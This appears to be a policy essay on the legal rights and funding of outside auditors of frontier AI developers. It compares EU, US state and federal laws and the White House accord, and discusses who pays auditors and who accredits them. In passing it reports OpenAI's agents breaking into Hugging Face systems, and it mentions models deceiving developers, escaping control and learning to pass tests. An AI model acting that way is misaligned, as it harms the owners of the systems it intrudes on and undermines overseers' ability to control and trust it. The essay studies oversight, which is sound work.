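When Anthropic dropped part of METR's assessment, METR had no right to finish it. A law can create such a right, but how much it helps depends on who may examine a system, what they may see, who decides whether they get access, and what penalty a company faces for refusing. The table compares the main laws and pledges on these points as of December 2026.

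| Law or pledge | Who may look | At what | Who decides | Penalty for refusing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission or experts it appoints | Documents, the model, source code | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | In force since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators | The model | The developer, which picks them | None under the code itself | Voluntary, since 2025 |
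| EU Digital Services Act | Approved researchers | Data from the largest platforms and search engines | A national regulator | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover | In force |
| California SB 53 | Nobody gains a right to inspect | Published safety plans and reports | The developer | Up to $1 million for breaking the law | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody gains a right to inspect | Published safety plans and reports | The developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking the law | Starts 1 January 2027 |
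| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit | The law requires an audit; the developer picks the auditor | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Signed; audits start in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | A hired auditor; for the largest developers, also a licensed verifier | Records, staff and systems | The law requires an audit; the developer picks the auditor | Up to $1 million a day | Bill only |
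| New York City hiring law | An auditor independent of the employer and the tool's maker | Results of hiring tools for different groups | The employer | Up to $1,500 per violation | In force; enforced since 2023 |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | The company's safety controls | The company | None | Voluntary; hire by 31 December 2026 |

Only the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act now let an outsider gain access when a company refuses it. Neither helps an auditor who decides independently to examine a chatbot, because the European Commission chooses the experts under the AI Act, and the Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines rather than AI models in general.

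### The European Commission's power to inspect models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. It can demand documents from the developer. If those are not enough to assess compliance, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then give access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for refusing.

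Experts with this power wouldn't have to negotiate for access, as the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in did. But the act's duties mostly apply to models on the EU market, so the power might not cover models that a company uses only internally. Outside experts also can't start an inspection themselves, though a scientific panel that advises the Commission can alert it to a risk, and the Commission then decides what to do.

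General-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the act's separate rules on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, until as late as December 2027. The proposal would not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

The high-risk rules are also the only part of the act that explicitly requires outside audits, according to *AI Audits*, a 2025 legal memo. An approved body reviews the provider's quality system and rechecks it periodically. Most providers of hiring and lending systems can check their own compliance instead, so this requirement does little to help fairness auditors.

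The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, covers outside evaluation of general-purpose models. According to *AI Audits*, developers who follow the code should include the results of independent evaluations in a report on each model, or explain why there are none. They can skip outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find anyone qualified. The code's example of an adequate search is a public call lasting 20 working days.

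By September 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had signed the code. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the passages on evaluators, and Meta had refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act, but they can propose another way to show that they comply. The code makes outside evaluation normal, but it doesn't give any particular evaluator the right to evaluate a system.

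### Researchers' right to platform data

Under the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for internal data from very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. If the regulator approves the researcher and the project, it orders the company to provide the data. The company has 15 days to object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, and it must then suggest an alternative. The regulator makes the final decision.

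The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, study risks to the EU public and disclose their funding. A university group could apply for data on how a recommendation algorithm treats teenagers, but a commercial audit firm could not.

Enforcement so far has concerned an older part of the law, which gives researchers access to data that is already public. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome. In December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. These cases suggest that the Commission will act against companies that refuse access, but they are weak evidence about access to internal data, which companies have more reason to resist.

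The law can apply to an AI model that is part of a large platform, as Grok is on X. It applies to a separate chatbot only if the Commission designates the service as a very large platform or search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold for designation, and the Commission began assessing whether to designate it.

### California and New York

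American state laws have focused on disclosure by developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model and notify the state of serious incidents. Developers must also describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but the law firm Latham & Watkins points out that they write this policy themselves and don't have to undergo an audit.

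According to *AI Audits*, an earlier version of SB 53 required annual outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers deleted the requirement in September 2025. The New York bill also lost its annual audit requirement. The memo argues that without audits, both states rely on developers' own statements and on punishing false ones afterwards.

These laws still help auditors a little by giving them a company's published claims to check. If a company promises to run a certain test before each release, an outsider can ask for evidence that it did and report any refusal. A false statement about catastrophic risk can also lead to a penalty.

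Incident reports could help auditors decide where to look, but California's law covers only "critical safety incidents", a definition that leaves out some of the most informative cases. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI therefore did not have to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt.

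### The Illinois audit law

Illinois went further in July 2026 by passing the first US law to require outside audits of frontier developers. The law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 exceeds this compute threshold and that Llama 3.1 405B is well below it. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

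The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted copies of everything the developer publishes under the law. The act doesn't mention a right to question staff or query a model. An auditor could argue that it can't check test results without running the model, but a developer could reply that a model is not "material". A court might have to decide whether the act covers access to the model.

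The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and may ban copying or even note-taking. Those limits protect secrets, but an auditor who can't take notes would struggle to compare two versions of a hundred-page risk report, a comparison METR made for Anthropic's August report.

The developer has 30 days after the audit to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. It can remove trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. This disclosure improves on METR's four-company report, where redactions were unmarked. But the developer still makes the redactions and has to give the state only the redacted version. Two earlier bills, Illinois's HB 3506 and Michigan's HB 4668, would have let the attorney general inspect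 the full report. The Michigan bill set a start date of January 2026 but had not become law when Illinois acted.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, including failure to have the audit done, and $3 million for each later one. A company that skipped its first audit might therefore pay no more than an AAL-2 audit would have cost. Anthropic spent about $4.5 million an hour on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so even the larger penalty equals about 40 minutes of that spending. Bad publicity would probably worry such a company more than the fine.

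The audit is also narrow in scope. The auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own published framework, and assesses its internal controls. The framework concerns catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so the audit would not help someone who suspects that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to women.

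### The FRONTIER Act

Six US House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. The bill has two levels of audit, depending on a developer's size over the previous three years.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI development spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
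| Outside check | Annual audit of whether the developer follows its own framework | The annual audit, plus continuing assessment of whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |
| Who does it | A qualified auditor with no financial interest in the developer | For the continuing assessment, a verifier with a federal licence |

The annual audit in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely resembles the one in Illinois, but the act settles some of the doubts about access. The auditor would get "timely" access to records, personnel and systems as well as materials. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, so a developer that refused access for a year could owe $365 million.

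The licensed verifiers would have a stronger position still. They would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't read a damaging draft and withdraw, as companies could in METR's four-company assessment. Verifiers would have to list any limits on what they could examine. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

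The bill also removes the requirement that someone be hurt before a loss of control or theft of weights becomes reportable. On a plain reading, the Hugging Face break-in would have been reportable under the bill.

Its redaction rules are less clear. One clause gives the government a redacted copy of the annual audit report, while another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the government the unredacted version. Congress would need to reconcile the two, because a regulator who sees only the redacted version can't judge whether the redactions were justified.

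The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A national rule would spare developers having to prepare similar evidence in several formats. But if Congress passed the ban on state rules and then weakened the audits, Illinois could not require stronger ones.

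Congress has been slow to act on the bill. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that a cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pressing in August for a September committee vote and new language on containing models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor. On 25 November, Goyal and colleagues still described federal audit requirements as proposals. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then.

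OpenAI has endorsed the plan to require independent audits, CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Its support makes it harder to argue that mandatory audits are unworkable for a large developer, though a company may also back such a plan because it prefers one federal law to several state ones.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the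 board receives the reports.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met officials and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the full list:

| Date | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
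| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

The White House statement describes the external auditor's job as monitoring model safety, according to The Jerusalem Post article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could meet that description with a team that tests its models for months or with a consultant who reads its policies. There is no deadline for finishing the audits. The auditor may start before there is much to check, because companies don't need minimum standards for their controls until a month after the deadline for hiring the auditor.

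Anthropic and OpenAI might satisfy the accord with the evaluators who already work in their offices. The pledge could make more difference at Nvidia and xAI if they have no similar arrangement. The public could best judge the pledge's effect if each company named its auditor, published the terms of access and said when the first report was due. The accord's value will depend on details like these because nobody can sue a company for breaking it.

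### A law that most employers seemed to ignore

A legal requirement to audit can still produce few audits, as it has in New York City. A 2021 city law bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

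Lucas Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. Only 18, fewer than 5 per cent, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice to applicants. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and the employer is the first to judge whether a tool does so. An applicant who finds no audit on a company's website therefore can't tell whether the company is breaking the law.

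The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years, probably because applicants rarely know that software rejected them.

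*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the civil liberties group Center for Democracy and Technology (2026), cites New York City's law as one that seems too narrow to have changed what employers do. The newer laws on frontier developers should avoid part of this problem, because few companies train models large enough to be covered, Illinois requires those companies to register, and the FRONTIER Act would create a public list of them. But the thresholds depend partly on how much computing a company used for training, which the largest developers no longer disclose. A regulator needs the power to check that figure, or a company could decide for itself that the law doesn't apply, as employers could in New York.

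### What bank examiners and accountants can demand

METR's staff have very different powers from the bank examiners Anthropic has compared them to. Under US law, a federal examiner may examine all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. The bank doesn't choose the examiner, approve the questions or end the examination early.

Bank examinations are mostly confidential, but a public authority sees all the evidence and can order changes. That would be a reasonable model for AI developers' secrets that might help a rival or an attacker. A law could require developers to give a regulator the complete audit report even when the published version leaves out a lot, but Illinois's law doesn't.

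Companies hire and pay their own financial auditors, as they do most AI auditors, but the law gives financial auditors leverage. In Britain, an auditor has a right of access to a company's books at all times and can require explanations from its officers and employees. Knowingly misleading the auditor is a crime. In the United States, a listed company must file audited accounts. If it withholds important records, the auditor can decline to give an opinion, and the company then fails to meet its filing duty. This threat makes most companies cooperate without a dispute over each document.

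AI auditors have nothing similar. A developer can release a model after a critical report or without any report, and the Illinois law doesn't change that. Under that law, an auditor would record the developer's failures, and the attorney general could then seek a penalty. The FRONTIER Act comes closer for the largest developers, because a verifier's warning could lead to an order suspending the model, but only if the danger were catastrophic and imminent.

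Accountants start with records that companies must keep as they operate. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without records made at the time and truly independent verification, oversight under the FRONTIER Act would begin too late. The bill's audit section requires developers to keep the audit report and anything they redact, but it doesn't mention checkpoints or logs. Requiring developers to preserve some of both might help auditors more than a broader right of access would.

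### Arguments against compulsory audits

The risk of leaks is a serious objection to audits. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists it alongside extra cost and damage to a company's reputation, and argues that practices from other industries can partly reduce all three. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act address leaks by letting developers require auditors to work on site and keep information confidential, but a developer could also use those rules to slow an audit down. The FRONTIER Act handles this well for its licensed verifiers by requiring that security restrictions on them be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect secrets. The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act's rules for annual audits lack that condition.

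Cost is a weaker objection for the companies these laws cover. A $1 million audit is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company just meeting the Illinois threshold. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and three such audits would add 0.3 per cent to that minimum. Several incompatible audits would cost more, but *AI Audits* suggests that developers could use the EU code's model report as a common file and attach whatever else each state requires.

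The objection that audits become box-ticking is harder to answer, because a developer whose framework promises very little can follow it perfectly. Under the Illinois law, the auditor would then report full compliance, and the company could advertise the result. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed auditing system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The laws already neglect the harms that affect people most, because they focus on catastrophes rather than on bias and bad medical advice, which are much more common.

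Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, defends the FRONTIER Act partly because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. Verifiers would propose their own methods to the government and judge whether a developer's framework is adequate, as well as whether the developer follows it. They could update a test when models learn to pass it. They could also lose their licence if their methods became obsolete or the models they had approved proved unsafe.

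The bill defines adequate protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no settled way to measure either, so verifiers could disagree, and developers would prefer the most lenient one. The choice of auditor therefore matters as much as the right of access. Requiring verifiers to publish their methods and the reasons for their judgements would at least let other experts challenge them.

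There may also be too few qualified auditors. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois rules to limit the choice of auditor in the short term, because accounting firms may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or enough independence. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a mandate would send more companies to the same small group of auditors.

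The laws allow some time for new auditors to train. Illinois gives developers and auditors until 2028, and the FRONTIER Act wouldn't require continuing assessment until a year after the government had licensed a verifier with capacity for a client. The Act's approach avoids forcing developers to hire someone unqualified, but if nobody obtained a licence, the largest developers would never have to undergo the stricter check. A fixed deadline with a public body as a fallback would prevent this. However, the Commerce Department's testing centre would need a much larger staff to fill that role.

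## Who can pay for audits without controlling them?

A developer that hires its own auditor can hire a different one next time, and the Illinois law doesn't change that. Money can also influence an audit in less obvious ways. Brundage and colleagues report that organisations assessing AI get most of their funding from philanthropy and payments from AI companies. They list several alternatives but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about how well each works.

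| Who pays | Main conflict | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| The audited developer | The auditor wants repeat business | Standard contracts; an outside body that assigns the auditor |
| Donors | They choose the topics and may own shares in developers | Many donors, with their interests disclosed |
| The developer, through free computing | It can cut off the supply | Credits that a neutral fund buys in advance |
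| A government | It may also promote the industry or be in dispute with a company | A budget fixed for several years; published results |
| The whole industry, through a levy | Companies lobby over the rate, and politicians can cut it | A formula set in law |
| Insurers | They care most about losses they would have to cover | Published findings; other funding for the risks they exclude |

### Fees and donations

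Charging developers for audits makes the companies that create the risk pay for checking it. But Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts may approve whatever the client does, as they say happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. OpenAI's offer to pay testers regardless of their results only partly solves this, because a tester may still want the next contract. Auditors of frontier AI also have few potential clients. An auditor with five equal clients loses 20 per cent of its income when one leaves, compared with 0.2 per cent for an accounting firm with 500.

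Little information about individual audits is public, so anyone budgeting for one has to rely on estimates such as those of Brundage and colleagues, which start at $300,000.

METR takes no fees from developers. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations such as Pew and Packard, wealthy individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. It now also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In an older post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, was open to donations from individual employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of METR's funding.

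Impala's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research Inc*, a profile on a website about nonprofits, lists METR's revenue as $13.6 million and its expenses as $8.2 million for 2025. In *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR said it could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main workstreams, which are assessing risk, measuring what models can do, and testing how well companies monitor them. The total, about $15 million, is nearly twice the expenses Impala lists. It comes from an appeal for funds, so it reflects METR's ambitions more than the price of an audit. In *Progress Report March* (2026), METR credits donors with helping it hire more researchers and presents its report on four AI companies as work those donors supported.

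Donors can also have conflicts of interest. METR lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its support. Jaan Tallinn, a major source of that fund's money, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. A ban on employees' donations doesn't cover investors like Tallinn, though these ties don't show that he influenced METR's work.

One donor can also become hard to replace. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a $22.7 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Much of what outsiders know about training costs comes from Epoch AI's estimates, although it isn't an auditor. Donors also decide which harms get attention, and a donor worried about catastrophes may not pay to find out whether a hiring tool rejects older applicants.

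### What an auditor's computing costs

METR accepts free use of developers' models, which Barnes listed among METR's conflicting incentives. OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs and, according to the plan Mowshowitz quotes, will supply the tools and computing that Apollo needs.

These gifts can be large. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, or about 85 working days. If they used AI at the same rate, the bill would be

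6 × $2,400 × 85 = $1,224,000

That is about 0.25 per cent of the estimated $490 million cost of training Grok 4. Many funders who could not pay to retrain a model can therefore afford an audit that studies an existing one.

The estimate could be too high or too low, because an auditor who mostly reads documents would use less AI, and one who runs thousands of long agent tests could use much more. List prices also probably overstate what the computing costs OpenAI. Still, assuming each auditor costs $300,000 a year in salary and overheads, the six would cost $600,000 for four months, half the estimated cost of the AI they use.

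An evaluator could therefore refuse all payment and still depend heavily on a developer. If 20 METR staff each used $2,400 of free AI a day for 250 days, the gift would be worth $12 million at list prices, nearly as much as the annual revenue Impala lists. METR may use far less. METR and other evaluators could help readers by publishing the value of the free computing they receive from each company.

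Only the developer can run a model it hasn't released, so an auditor can't buy the computing elsewhere. But a foundation or public fund could pay the developer in advance for a fixed amount of computing, so the audit wouldn't depend on donated computing that the developer could withdraw halfway through.

### Government institutes

Governments can pay for audits without asking the developer for anything. In plans published in October 2025, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) allocated the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The later sums are meant to maintain current operations, but at 2 per cent inflation, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27, while the models get more numerous and harder to test. The institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to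 the department's annual report for 2025/26, but DSIT gives no cost per test.

The US centre has much less money. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress ask for more, puts its 2026 budget at $10 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts it at $11 million and reports a request for $28 million in 2027. The same request would cut the total budget of its parent agency, NIST, from $1.18 billion to $854 million, excluding congressional earmarks.

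A bill to give the centre a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

Public funding creates different conflicts of interest. According to the budget request, the centre would advance America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". An agency with that goal may hesitate to publish a damaging report about an American developer.

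Companies can also give money to the governments that test them. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced £5.6 million from OpenAI for the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million led by the AI Security Institute. The conflict of interest is milder because the fund pays for research rather than tests of OpenAI's models, but it would be better if a different public body ran it.

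### What a levy can and can't separate

American companies already pay a levy to fund the supervision of financial auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers accounting firms, sets audit standards, inspects the firms' work and can discipline them. The board adopts a budget each year and divides a fee among listed companies and brokers, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). The commission must approve both the budget and the fee.

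The PCAOB's fee for 2026 is $306 million, with $280.3 million owed by listed companies and $25.7 million by brokers, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026). A listed company's share depends on its market value, so the company can't pay less when an inspector criticises its auditor, or pay more for a gentler inspection.

However, the levy funds only the inspectors. Listed companies still hire and pay the accountants who audit them. Under an exact copy of the PCAOB for AI, developers would still pay their own auditors, and inspectors would check the auditors' work. To prevent developers from influencing the findings through payment, a levy would have to fund the audits too, and the body holding the money would have to choose the auditors.

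Bank supervision comes closer to separating payment from control. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency charges national banks fees under a fixed schedule and sends its own examiners. But banks could still choose their regulator by changing their legal status. The mortgage lender Countrywide did this in 2007, moving to a different federal regulator that was also funded by fees from the institutions it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Congress later abolished that regulator. An AI levy would need to prevent this kind of switching, for example by not letting developers choose among licensed bodies that compete for their fees.

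The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from pollution control. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, normally hired and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less.

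The experiment changed the payment, the choice of auditor and the rechecking at the same time, so it can't show how much each one mattered. It is also easier to recheck a measurement of chimney smoke than a judgement about whether a model might deceive its developer. But neither random assignment nor a central pool depends on what is being audited, and both would be cheap to try with AI.

At its rate of spending in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would pay about $40 million a year under a 0.1 per cent levy on computing and infrastructure, more than two and a half times what METR's three workstreams could use. But a few AI developers would owe most of such a levy and could lobby together to reduce it, whereas the PCAOB spreads its fee over thousands of companies.

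A levy also doesn't protect an overseer from the government that approves its budget. The SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent to $362 million and the fee that funds it by 18.4 per cent, CFO Dive reports. It also cut the chair's pay by 52 per cent and other board members' pay by 42 per cent. SEC chair Paul Atkins said the fee "functions as a tax" on public companies, according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). Atkins may be right that the board was spending too much, but an AI overseer whose budget was voted on every year would have to worry about offending politicians. Fixing the levy's rate for several years would reduce that pressure.

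### Insurers

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a good reason to want an accurate audit. Insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in the 1890s because faulty wiring caused fires. Brundage and colleagues think insurers could also be natural clients for AI auditors. Two of those colleagues are from the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the idea.

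Insurers have more reason to audit for some harms than for others. Suppose a policy pays up to $50 million and an AI system causes $1 billion in damage. The insurer bears 5 per cent of the loss, so it has little financial reason to study how a $1 billion accident differs from a $50 million one. It would rather spend its audit budget on common claims, such as those caused by a customer-service agent that promises refunds it shouldn't. Discrimination may also get little attention if the people affected never learn about it and don't sue.

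Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies, while others sell special cover for it. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit AI cover. They expect insurance to work better for the everyday risks of using AI than for the very uncertain risks of developing the most advanced models. Insurers are therefore a promising source of money for product audits, but somebody else would have to fund most audits of catastrophic risk.

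### Could auditors use public computers?

Several governments share computing power with researchers. The table shows how long each of three public supercomputers would take to repeat well-known training runs if an auditor could use the whole machine. All three use Nvidia's GH200 chips, which the calculation treats as equal to H100s.

| Machine | Chips | OLMo 3 32B | Llama 3.1 405B | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
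| Isambard-AI, UK | 5,448 | 11 days | 7 months | 5 years |
| Alps, Switzerland | About 10,750 | 5 days | 3.5 months | 2.6 years |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | 2.5 days | 7 weeks | 14 months |

No group gets a whole national supercomputer for that long, but one with a twentieth of Isambard-AI could train OLMo 3 32B in about seven months. Reproducing a mid-sized open model is therefore realistic for a university group that has a large allocation and can wait months for the result. The Swiss team behind Apertus trained its 70-billion-parameter model on Alps. Training two small models that differ in one safety method would take much less time.

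Isambard-AI is part of the UK's AI Research Resource, which the government plans to expand twentyfold, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Twenty machines like Isambard-AI could repeat Grok 4's training in about three months. But if the computing used for the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year, the expanded resource will be far too small to repeat the newest models' training by the time it is finished.

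The US National AI Research Resource is a collection of public and donated computing systems, and researchers at American universities and nonprofits can apply to use it. Its pilot started in 2024 with roughly the capacity of 4,000 to 5,000 H100s, but this was spread over many machines and couldn't all be used for one large run. MacKenzie reports in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that the House passed a bill with $30 million in new money for the resource. At $2.74 per H100-hour, that would pay for about 11 million hours, or 40 per cent of what training Llama 3.1 405B needs.

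California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. SB 53 set up a group to design it and report by 1 January 2027, after which the state would still have to pay for the machines. Time on European supercomputers mostly goes to researchers and companies in participating countries, who apply with a project. An application can take months, which is fine for a study of training methods but too slow for a test in the two weeks before a release.

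More chips don't help an auditor test closed models, which require API credits or access to the developer's own servers. The American pilot offers some credits, but companies including OpenAI and Anthropic donated them, which raises the problem of free computing again. Public machines are most useful for auditing open-weight models and for checking whether a safety method works at small scale.

### Too few auditors

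Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. In early 2026 they put METR's staff at 21 to 50 and Apollo's at about 15 to 20, and the UK institute had more than 100 technical staff.

That is enough people for some audits of the largest developers. If 100 of them did nothing else, they could complete 50 placements a year, each the size of Apollo's at OpenAI, or five at each of ten developers. But many of them do research, and each placement covers only part of one company. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could probably cover the whole industry at the lower levels of assurance, but not at the highest.

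Assembling an audit team with the right mix of skills is harder. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, 2026). A team without anyone who has run large-scale reinforcement learning would struggle to question the developers who run it.

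Specialists who could do this work can earn far more at the AI companies. Barnes called hiring METR's main constraint and said its fundraising limited its recruitment, because it competes with AI developers for staff. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told Congress that the government has the same difficulty. More stable funding would therefore greatly ease the shortage, though training new specialists would still take time.

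Brundage and colleagues suggest training graduate students, postdocs and professors as auditors, since many of them already have the technical skills and could use the income. A temporary ban on joining the audited company would make auditing less attractive to students, who may be looking for a job within months.

### Who would check the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme to raise standards. Everyone accredited would need basic knowledge of AI, audit methods and ethics, and could then qualify in a specialty such as biosecurity or information security. Unaccredited people could still do limited technical work under someone who is accredited.

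Another proposal is a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB that would set standards, inspect auditors and withdraw the accreditation of bad ones. It could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access and compare the conclusions. Governments would approve its standards, and a large part of its board would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could appoint and remove board members, to limit any one government's control.

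It would also need to pay well. Kara Stein, a PCAOB board member, called the law that lets the board match private-sector salaries "an essential policy tool", according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. The SEC's later pay cuts suggest that such a law can't protect salaries without a secure budget.

The most serious objection to formal qualifications for auditors is the lack of settled methods, a problem Cotra raised about loss-of-control risk. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that standards usually take years to update, while AI changes within months. An exam written in 2026 might certify people in tests that models have since learned to pass. Formal qualifications could also favour large accounting firms over small research groups, leaving fewer people to find new problems.

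Rules about auditors' conduct would stay useful longer than technical requirements. An accrediting body could start by requiring auditors to disclose their income, protect secrets, report what they couldn't examine and keep records that another team can follow. It could add technical requirements once different teams, given the same evidence, usually reach the same conclusion.

Repeat audits are the best way to find out whether they do, but repeating every audit would double the cost and the number of outsiders with access to secrets. The overseer could instead repeat a few audits, chosen at random each year, so that all auditors would know their work might be checked.

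Accreditation wouldn't protect auditors from lawsuits. An auditor who earns $500,000 from a report could face a claim for far more if the report makes a developer's share price fall, so careful firms may turn down the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who follow good practice, but warn against leaving victims with nobody to sue when an audited system causes harm. A reasonable compromise would protect an auditor from the developer's claims over an honest report, while leaving both liable to other people for their own negligence.
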